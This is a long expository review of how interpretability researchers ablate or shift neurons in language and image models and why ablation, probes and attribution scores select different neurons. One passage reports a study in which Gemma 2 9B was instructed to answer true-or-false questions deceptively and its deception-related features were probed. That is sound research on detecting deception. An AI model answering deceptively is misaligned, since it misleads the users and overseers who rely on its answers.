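Papers use different names for taking the value from a matched input with a different answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls it "resample ablation", and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) calls it "counterfactual ablation". It is the same operation as an interchange intervention, which researchers also use to test written explanations.

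Zero is an arbitrary value to set a neuron to. If neuron 412 always lies between 0.8 and 3.5, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and the output may get worse because zero is outside that range. Han and colleagues warn that this drop in quality can be unrelated to what the neuron does. The risk is smaller for hidden units that are usually at or near zero.

Mean ablation keeps a neuron's average contribution and removes only its variation across inputs. This suits a claim about tense better than zeroing does, because a neuron with the same value on every word cannot carry tense, yet zeroing it might still damage the output. But the mean can also be a value the neuron never takes on real inputs. For example, a neuron that takes the value 2 on past-tense verbs and −2 on present-tense verbs has a mean near zero.

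Resample and counterfactual ablation give each ablated neuron a value that occurs naturally, but the combination of values may not. If a model represents tense with 35 neurons and the researcher swaps the values of ten, the later layers receive ten signals for the present and 25 for the past, which no ordinary sentence would produce. Besides removing information, counterfactual ablation gives the model evidence for the wrong answer.

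### Ablation and translation in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tested their three rankings on multilingual BERT by changing the top *k* output coordinates of layer 2, 7 or 12. In each sentence, they changed these coordinates for every word that had the attribute, then recorded the word the model predicted in each position. They worked in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to identify the base form and grammar of the predicted words.

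The input had no hidden words, so the unaltered model only had to repeat it. The test therefore shows which neurons BERT uses to reproduce a visible word, and these may differ from the ones it uses to predict a hidden word.

The interventions were scored on two measures. The error rate is the share of predictions that differ from the original word. "Correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV) is the share of all predictions that keep the base form but change the attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". Such changes also count as errors, so a good intervention gives a high CLWV and an error rate not much above it.

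Zero ablation had very little effect. In most combinations of language, attribute and layer, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors did appear, CLWV stayed very low, because the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, it mostly produced nonsensical punctuation. The rankings did not differ clearly, and in some cases a reversed ranking did better than the original.

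The neurons left intact were evidently enough to reproduce the word, which fits the redundancy that other researchers have found in BERT. So even if the top 50 neurons for gender all carry gender, the test might not reveal it, because the model could still get gender from the other 718.

Antverg and Belinkov then tried moving the neurons towards another value of the attribute, which they call translation, in the geometric sense. To change a word from value *v* to value *v*′, they set

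*h*′(*n*) = *h*(*n*) + αₙ (*q*ᵥ′(*n*) − *q*ᵥ(*n*))

for each of the top *k* neurons. Here *h*(*n*) is the neuron's activation and *q*ᵥ(*n*) is its average on words with value *v*, as in the Probeless formula. With αₙ = 1, a neuron at its masculine average would move to its feminine average. In the experiments, αₙ falls from a maximum β for the top-ranked neuron to zero for the last of the 768. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate data and chose 8. Lower values gave a low CLWV, and higher ones caused too many other errors.

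Translation worked far better than ablation. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons gave a CLWV of 37% and an error rate of 49%. Ablating the same neurons by setting them to zero gave a CLWV of 0% and an error rate of 1%.

As *k* increases, CLWV rises and then levels off. The table gives its value at that point, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian | Probeless |
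|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless had the highest CLWV in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute and layer. The linear probe had the highest in the other five, including all three layers for English tense, and the Gaussian ranking never did. Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking. CLWV never exceeded 17% for English number or 15% for French tense.

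This is nearly the reverse of the order by probe accuracy. By that measure, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons, the linear one was best for large sets, and Probeless was usually last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. The reversal is less clear in XLM-R, where Probeless came first in 11 combinations and the linear probe in eight, with five ties. For English tense in layer 7 of that model, the linear ranking reached 34% and Probeless 9%. The Gaussian ranking did worst there too.

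### Why translation may favour Probeless

Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the same difference. For an attribute with two values, translation therefore moves Probeless's top *k* neurons further in total than any other set of *k* neurons. This would explain some of Probeless's higher error rate, and probably some of its higher CLWV, even if the model used the neurons in all three rankings equally.

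The comparison with reversed rankings has the same weakness. Antverg and Belinkov found that translating the neurons at the bottom of a ranking did not affect the output. But the neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking have almost identical averages for both values, so translation barely moves them. Moving every method's neurons the same total distance would make the comparison fairer.

Translation also moves neurons far beyond their ordinary activations. With β = 8, the top-ranked neuron's activation shifts by eight times its average gap between masculine and feminine words, quite possibly to a value it never takes on real text. The results show that changing these neurons can steer BERT's output, but they are weaker evidence that BERT relies on the neurons within their usual range, especially since smaller values of β had little effect.

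### How much the kind of ablation matters

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used 67 sets of sentence pairs, with each set testing one point of English grammar. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "these cats sleep" and "these cats sleeps", and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For each set, they selected the 1% of output coordinates whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these neurons and tested the model on other pairs from the same set.

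The effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the models, 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report that average activations in the five models were almost exactly zero, at around 0.0001 or less, which makes the two ablations practically the same operation. The high correlations in those models are therefore weak evidence that the choice of ablation hardly matters. GPT-2 XL is a more informative test because its averages often differ clearly from zero, and there the two ablations agreed only moderately.

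The comparison with random neurons changed more. These are the average falls in accuracy over all seven models, in percentage points:

| Ablation | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Switching to the mean made random ablation more than three times as damaging. The switch barely changes anything in five of the models, so nearly all of this increase must come from Gemma and GPT-2 XL. This suggests that ablating random neurons did about as much damage as ablating selected ones in those two models combined. This is an inference from averages, and separate figures for each model would settle it.

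Han and colleagues found that ablating neurons produced a stable pattern of effects, but the sizes of those effects were very unstable. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if each neuron's value were replaced with its value on a matched input, and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed a different task. With counterfactual ablation, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

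They repeated this on Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of ablation. Each cell gives the fall on other tasks in the same domain and then the fall on tasks in other domains, in percentage points:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
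| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three kinds of ablation support the conclusion that these neurons matter more within their own domain, but the damage to physical reasoning is eight times as large with counterfactual ablation as with mean ablation. The most damaged domain also changes, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zero ablation. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to have the largest effect because it actively misleads the model. Their selection method also estimates the effect of the swap used in counterfactual ablation, so it should favour neurons for which that swap matters.

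Li and Subramani studied smaller models, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition and science questions. They scored all hidden units on each of 1,000 examples and kept the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them. They measured task specificity as the damage from ablating a task's own neurons minus the average damage from ablating the other tasks' neurons. With zero ablation, this gap averaged 29.4 points for one attribution method and 26.8 for another; with mean ablation, it averaged 36.1 and 30.7. Accuracy drops under zero ablation correlated with those under mean ablation at 0.86 and 0.80 for the two methods, so the main conclusion again held, though the numbers changed somewhat.

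Both studies found that small sets of hidden units can matter much more to some tasks than to others. For whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, Li and Subramani found a gap of only 0.7 points with the first attribution method, because different tasks shared most of these components. They also found that the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. Han and colleagues' design could not reveal this problem because they added up each neuron's score over all of a task's examples, so a neuron could rank highly by mattering a lot in a few of them.

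A successful ablation doesn't show that a ranking is the only correct one. Li and Subramani's two attribution methods selected largely different neurons for the same task, with an average IoU of 0.16, but both sets showed a large specificity gap.

### Self-repair

Sometimes an ablation has a small effect because components in later layers change their output and partly compensate. This is called self-repair, and it differs from redundancy, in which a copy of the removed neuron continues as before. Either can make an important neuron look unimportant in an ablation test.

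Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, review several earlier cases of self-repair, including attention heads in GPT-2 that appear to act as backups for other heads. They credit Rushing and Nanda with the most systematic study, which found late neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

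Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is a fixed relationship that exists before any ablation. Suppose an early neuron adds 5 points to a model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the early one adds. In the intact model, their combined contribution is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the early neuron's signal changes the later neuron's contribution from −2 to 0, so the preference falls by 3 points rather than 5. The later neuron appears to compensate for the loss, but it is still subtracting 40% of the early neuron's contribution, which is now zero.

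A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on only after damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore place every ablation on a common scale, the dose λ. If a neuron has the value *a* on an input and *a*′ on a matched input with the opposite answer, and *m* is the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

The unaltered value has a dose of +1, the matched input's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. For neuron 412, whose two values are 3.0 and 1.0, resample ablation with the unrelated word's value gives a dose of +0.5, mean ablation gives −0.4, and zero ablation gives −2. Resample ablation therefore leaves half of the tense signal in place, while zero ablation more than reverses it. For a neuron with values of 0.5 and −0.5, zero would be the neutral midpoint. Ranking neurons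 by the damage that zeroing them causes is therefore risky, because the same kind of ablation can be mild for one neuron and extreme for another.

### What happens as the dose changes

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked each model to judge whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement with another that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the verdict by how much higher the model scored the correct answer than the wrong one.

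In each model, one or two "core" neurons supported the verdict on both true and false statements. Setting only these neurons to their values on the partner statement reduced the total effect on the verdict by 53 to 57%. In Llama, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for the reduction.

Next, they looked for later neurons and other directions in the weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, using only the models' weights. They set the core to different doses and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. If a component has a fixed relationship to the core, its contribution *E* should follow a straight line:

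*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight that opposes the core. If γ is positive, it is a relay that passes the core's signal on. When the dose drops from its intact level to zero, a counterweight's contribution rises from own + γ to own, which looks like a repair of size −γ. The contribution of a backup that switches on after damage would instead stay level over some range of doses as the dose fell, and then rise.

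Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range of responses, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. As they moved the core towards large negative doses, one counterweight in Gemma went from −2.1, opposing the correct verdict, to +3.9, supporting it. This fits the idea that the counterweight's opposition to the core is fixed, because opposing the core helps the correct answer once the core pushes towards the wrong one.

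They also checked whether the weights alone could predict the strength of the response. The better a later component's incoming weights matched the core's outgoing vector, the larger the absolute value of γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. But the same measure correlated about as well with each component's ordinary effect on the verdict, so it isn't specific to repair.

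There is good evidence that many of these components respond gradually, but Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond this evidence. They chose the later components for their link to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The straight line also needs separate "own" values for true and false statements, and it fails in Mistral without them. They acknowledge that the results at doses of ±½ show a smooth response but don't rule out shapes other than a straight line. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. Outside the true-or-false task, they tested the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify which of two people a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights.

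If this is right, ablation is less misleading than self-repair made it seem. In the two-neuron example, the measured loss of 3 points is the early neuron's net effect in the intact model. It is misleading only if read as the neuron's direct contribution, which is 5 points. A backup that switches on after damage would be a worse problem, because ablation would then measure a model that works differently from the intact one.

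### Controls for an intervention

Random neurons are a necessary comparison, because changing enough neurons will damage any model. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 0.5% of neurons, accuracy fell by 5.34 points for the selected neurons and 0.97 points for random ones. At 5%, it fell by 15.17 and 12.72 points, so most of the damage no longer depended on which neurons they chose.

The random neurons should also come from the same layers as the selected ones. In a finer search, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the neurons most responsive to subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. A random sample from the whole model would come mostly from other layers, so a difference in damage could reflect the layer. Chang and colleagues had to leave out the bottom layer for a related reason, since ablating it damaged the model's memory of every text. For each selected neuron,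 a researcher can draw a random one from the same layer, and repeat the draw many times to see how much the damage varies by chance. If she uses translation, she should also shift the random neurons' activations as far as those of the selected ones.

Neurons selected for a different concept are a stricter control because they are probably also active and influential. Han and colleagues use this kind of control when they compare neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning. The three sets lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so depth is unlikely to explain why each set mainly affects its own domain.

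Researchers also have to check specificity in the output. If accuracy on past-tense verbs falls, the model could have lost tense, verbs or the ability to write at all. Antverg and Belinkov's CLWV separates these possibilities for single words, and in the Spanish example it shows that 12 of the 49 points of error were something other than a change of gender. To test whether the neurons affect other concepts, a researcher can measure number and person after intervening on tense.

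Finally, testing an intervention at only one strength is not enough. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, Antverg and Belinkov's translation moved the top-ranked neuron of an average word to a dose of about −15, but the straight-line law holds only between −1 and +1. Testing several doses within that range shows whether the output changes steadily as the neuron moves through its normal values. An effect that appears only at much larger doses shows that the neuron can steer the model, but not that the model uses it on ordinary text.

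## Why ablation and activation-based methods select different neurons

In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the neurons that gave the most accurate probes were often not the ones that best changed BERT's output. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that ranking neurons by activation and zeroing them one at a time had quite different success at finding planted neurons in the same model. A network small enough to work through by hand shows that methods can select different neurons even when each works as intended.

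### A network of four neurons

Suppose a concept *c* is present in half of all inputs (*c* = 1) and absent from the other half (*c* = 0). Neurons n1, n2 and n3 all equal *c*, and neuron n4 is 1 on every input. No other part of the network uses n3. The output equals n4 if n1 + n2 is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, so the intact network's output always equals *c*.

The table gives how much each neuron's average value differs between the two kinds of input, then the share of inputs on which each kind of ablation makes the output wrong. Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's value with the one it has on an input with the opposite *c*.

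| Neurons changed | Difference in averages | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| n2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| n3 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| n4 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| n1 and n2 together | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Probeless would rank n1, n2 and n3 equally and put n4 last. Zeroing one neuron at a time finds only n4. When *c* is 1, either n1 or n2 is enough to reach the threshold, so the output stays correct if one of them is zeroed, but zeroing both makes it wrong on every input with *c* = 1.

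Mean ablation of n4 has no effect, because n4 is always 1. Setting n1 to its mean of 0.5 gives a sum of 1.5 or 0.5, which is still on the correct side of the threshold. Setting both n1 and n2 to 0.5 gives a sum of 1 on every input, so the output is always 1, which is wrong when *c* = 0. Zero ablation of the same pair makes the output wrong when *c* = 1.

Counterfactual ablation identifies n1 and n2 even when neurons are ablated one at a time, because setting n1 to 1 when *c* is 0 is enough to turn the output on. This depends on the threshold. If the network had three copies of *c* and needed two of them to be 1, swapping the value of any single copy would not change the output.

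### Five causes of disagreement

Ablating n1 or n2 alone doesn't reveal its role because the two are redundant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that testing whether the output would differ without a component is systematically biased, because it misses causes whenever several are each sufficient on their own.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found an example of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, each in a different layer, promote words that start with a vowel after "an". The researchers ablated nearly all the other neurons in those layers, then removed members of the group and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 0.06 to 0.07 after removing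 any one of them, and 4.56 after removing all six. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave 0.68, even though removing it from the full group made almost no difference. A group that copies names from earlier in the text was less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy also makes activation-based selections somewhat arbitrary. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trained probes on hidden units to detect false answers and compared the selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. For a Qwen model, the selected neurons did no better than the random average at any set size from 4 to 256. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used lasso to select 53 to 92 neurons that help distinguish AI-written text from human writing. Replacing their activations with their means lowered the accuracy of a probe on all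 9,216 neurons by only 1.06 percentage points, even for the text generator with the clearest effect. This shows that other neurons also encode the information, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses it, because the ablation changes only the probe's input, not BERT's own computation.

Neuron n3 represents information that the network encodes but does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a case of this in transformers that process sequences of nested brackets, where researchers can compute the relevant variables exactly. Probes could read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets from the activations, but ablating the parts they read had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

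The network needs neuron n4 whatever the concept. Shilov and colleagues found 17 hidden units that were among the most important for more than 20% of prompts, and excluded these "always on" neurons from their groups. Ablation tests for tense and for gender could both rank such neurons highly. A difference in averages correctly gives n4 a score of zero for *c*, but scores based on the size of activations do not. Because n4 has an average activation of 1, against 0.5 for the others, ranking by average activation would put it first.

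Because neurons interact, the effects of ablating them individually do not add up to the effect of ablating them as a group. Zeroing n1 or n2 alone has no effect, but zeroing both causes failures on half the inputs. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of ablating groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the individual effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but the group effect was positive for 90% of them. Noise may explain part of this, because individual scores were barely reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.059 between two halves of the data, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100. But random noise alone would be very unlikely to make all 50 sums negative.

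The remaining cause is the replacement value, which can make even two ablation tests disagree. Mean ablation misses n4 completely. Zero and mean ablation usually agree better than this in real models, but not always. Li and Subramani report necessity scores of 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation, but 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation, for the neurons that one attribution method selected in two Llama-3.2-3B models.

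### Class preference and importance in image networks

The debate about concept-selective neurons and importance began with image networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

(μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any one class, and μ_−max is its average across all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one class. They then ablated each unit by setting it to zero and measured how much the network's overall loss rose. They chose zero because setting units to their means did more damage in a preliminary comparison. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, meaning one filter's responses across the image.

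A neuron with a strong preference is not necessarily important to the network. The rank correlation between preference and the effect of ablation was only 0.095 in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and −0.428 in a convolutional network for ten classes of object, mostly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ablating strongly selective units did no more damage than ablating others. In the four-neuron network, the correlation would be −1, since zeroing the neurons with the highest preference score has no effect, while n4 has the lowest score and the largest effect. Early layers may contain many units like n4, which detect edges or colours that every class requires, although Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

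Their result also depends on measuring importance over all classes. If a unit were essential for one ImageNet class and irrelevant to the rest, removing it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) raises this objection and reports that removing a single unit often severely reduces accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's class preference predicts this reduction reasonably well.

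*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-2, using learned combinations of neurons that respond to particular names. Removing one combination reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 on average when the combination responds to that name, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Removing five together lowered the average preference across all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.47, and 98.4% of answers were still correct.

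Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop concept-selective neurons, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Its follow-up, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), describes networks trained with a penalty on class preference. The networks did not need class preference to perform well, and in some cases learning it made performance worse. This is evidence about what training requires, but a network trained without the penalty may still rely on its concept-selective neurons.

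### Probes against ablation, group by group

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested probes and ablation on the same groups of units in four image networks. For each class and layer, they computed every unit's average activation on images of the class and on other images. They sorted the units into four equal strips by the difference between these two averages, then divided each strip into four by overall activation. They trained a linear probe on each of the 16 resulting groups. They also zeroed each whole group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked list of guesses.

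Probes were most accurate with units that strongly preferred the class and with units that strongly preferred other classes. Ablation did the most damage only among units that both preferred the class and were highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing this group lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases, but the drop for the junco, a bird, never exceeded 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, other groups of units also mattered.

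Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes and ablation are only weakly related, but part of the mismatch comes from ablating units by setting them to zero. A unit that responds mainly to other classes is nearly inactive on pictures of juncos. A probe can use this low activation as evidence for a junco by giving the unit a negative weight, but zeroing the unit on those pictures changes little. Zeroing also changes a unit's activation by *a*, and units with a high *a* − *b* and a high *a* + *b* have the highest *a*. The group whose ablation does the most damage is therefore also the group whose activations change most. Replacing units' activations with their values from pictures of another class would test whether the inactive units matter too.

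### Which scores find groups that pass ablation tests

Shilov and colleagues made the most direct comparison in a large language model. They look for communities, small groups of hidden units that work together on many prompts, without choosing any concept beforehand. The method has four steps:

1. On each prompt, score every hidden unit at the last token and keep the top five in each layer. The standard score is |*a* × *g*|, where *a* is the neuron's activation and *g* is the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction.
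2. Link two neurons if they appear together on many more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the network of links into communities of at most 128 neurons, at several levels of fineness.
4. Test the communities by zero ablation.

A community explains a prompt if three conditions hold for the same set of layers. First, removing the community changes the next-token probabilities substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Second, removing all neurons in those layers except the "always on" ones also changes the probabilities by at least 0.7. Third, keeping only the community and the "always on" neurons in those layers changes the probabilities little (at most 0.2). The second condition excludes layers that the prediction doesn't need, where any community would seem sufficient.

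Coverage is the share of prompts that at least one community explains in at least one layer. It was 10.3% in the main experiment, which used ten million prompts for finding communities and about as many for testing. It fell to 3.3% when a single community had to explain at least 12 layers. An "explained" prompt is therefore one where a few neurons account for what some layers contribute, though the rest of the model may still do most of the computation.

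To compare scores, Shilov and colleagues repeated the search with one million prompts and changed only the score in the first step. They measured coverage on the same 852,263 prompts each time, using up to 10,000 communities:

| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
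| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of the outgoing vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The shuffled baseline consists of the communities found with the standard score, with neurons randomly swapped between communities within each layer. All three activation-only scores did slightly worse than this baseline. It is a stronger comparison than groups of random hidden units would be, because it still consists of neurons that the gradient score had selected as important.

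The gap is large, but the tests favour gradients because all three set neurons to zero, and activation times gradient is a first-order estimate of how that changes the prediction. The activation-only scores also differ from those of Probeless or IoU, since they select the most active neurons on a single prompt and never compare inputs with and without a concept. The result is good evidence that high activation is a poor sign of importance to a prediction, but it doesn't show how well a contrast between past and present verbs would do.

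Activations are still useful when combined with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron. Multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%.

### Other comparisons in language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, examined seven ways of ranking neurons in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their neurons are rows of weight matrices, so zeroing one silences a single output of an attention or feed-forward matrix. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity, which should stay low if the model can do without them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, along with how closely a ranking from 8 text samples matched one from 128:

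| Method | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method | 0.913 | 830.4 |

Of the three methods, mean activation gives the most reproducible ranking but by far the worst one for this purpose. The ranking carries some information, since zeroing its highest-ranked 30% raised perplexity further, to 930,749, but it also gives low ranks to many rows that the model depends on. Reproducibility is therefore no evidence that a ranking is causally correct. Disagreement between methods also doesn't show that either has failed. In a further test on refusal, the two attribution methods shared only 3 to 6% of their top rows, yet zeroing either set made models refuse harmful requests more often.

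Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared a probe with gradients in Gemma 2 9B, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance.

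Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings changed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. When the researchers derived the rankings from half the data and tested 28 features on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% of answers changing against 8.5%. Some gap is expected from the selection alone, because the probe-only features are by definition ones the answer is less sensitive to. They still changed far more answers than random features did, which suggests that the probe contains some information about what the model uses.

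### Whether disagreement means that one method is wrong

One view is that the methods measure different things, so both can be right. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) supports this view with experiments on image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, although changing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, changing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The paper concludes that an intervention shows what influences a prediction, but not whether it does so by carrying the relevant information. In the four-neuron network, zeroing n4 breaks the output, but only its activations show that it carries no information about *c*. Someone who wants to monitor *c* could use n3 as well as n1, whether or not the network uses n3.

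One can extend this view by arguing that an activation difference is itself causal evidence, but for the link from the input to the neuron. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that when experimenters control the stimulus, a model that predicts neural activity from the stimulus supports causal statements. Similarly, if changing "walks" to "walked" changes a neuron's activation, the change in the input caused that response. Ablation tests the link from the neuron to the output.

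The opposing view is that only interventions on neurons count as evidence, because the interesting claims are about how a model produces its output. Hayne and colleagues favour this view, recommending that interpretability focus on causally important units. The case against classifiers is strong. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, points out that they are not designed to track causes and work just as well when they predict a cause from its effect. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) shows that they can use features that are not causes, as in the "yesterday" example, and can also miss real causes. If X2 affects the response only through X1, a classifier with access to X1 does not need X2 and drops it. In a language model, when random neurons predict a concept nearly as well as selected ones, there is also the problem that so much of the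 model "encodes the concept" that saying so explains little about any particular neuron.

The causal view is right for claims that the model depends on a neuron, but ablation can still select the wrong neurons. In the four-neuron network, zeroing single neurons selects n4, mean ablation selects none, and counterfactual ablation selects n1 and n2. Only counterfactual ablation identifies the neurons through which *c* reaches the output, because it requires both that the neuron's value differ between the two inputs and that the output respond to that difference.

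Selecting the neurons that appear on both an activation-based list and a zero-ablation list is not an adequate shortcut, because a neuron can be on both even if its response to *c* doesn't affect the output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when *c* is 1 and 1 when *c* is 0, and the output depends only on whether that activation is above zero. The activation differs with *c*, and zeroing it breaks the output, but swapping its two natural values leaves the output unchanged. Mueller illustrates the same gap with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and survives by ducking. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life.

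## Scoring written explanations against a neuron's activations

The methods compared so far start from a concept and look for its neurons. Researchers can also start from a neuron and write a description of the inputs that activate it, such as "past-tense verbs". Since 2023, they have mostly had language models write these descriptions, because doing it by hand would take years. They usually grade the descriptions automatically too, by testing how well another model can predict the neuron's activations from the description alone.

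### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this test at OpenAI. They used it on the hidden units of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 served both as the explainer, which writes the description, and as the simulator, which predicts activations from it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
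2. Show the explainer the excerpts with the highest activations, with each token's activation next to it, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the simulator the description and some new excerpts. It predicts an activation between 0 and 10 for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) write in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the sample contains 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and that the explainer sees the top five. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say that there are 50,000 excerpts and that the explainer sees the top 20.

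Here is how two descriptions of the invented neuron 412, which responds to the ending "-ed", might do on one short sentence:

| | She | walked | the | red | dog | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "past-tense verbs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words ending in -ed" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

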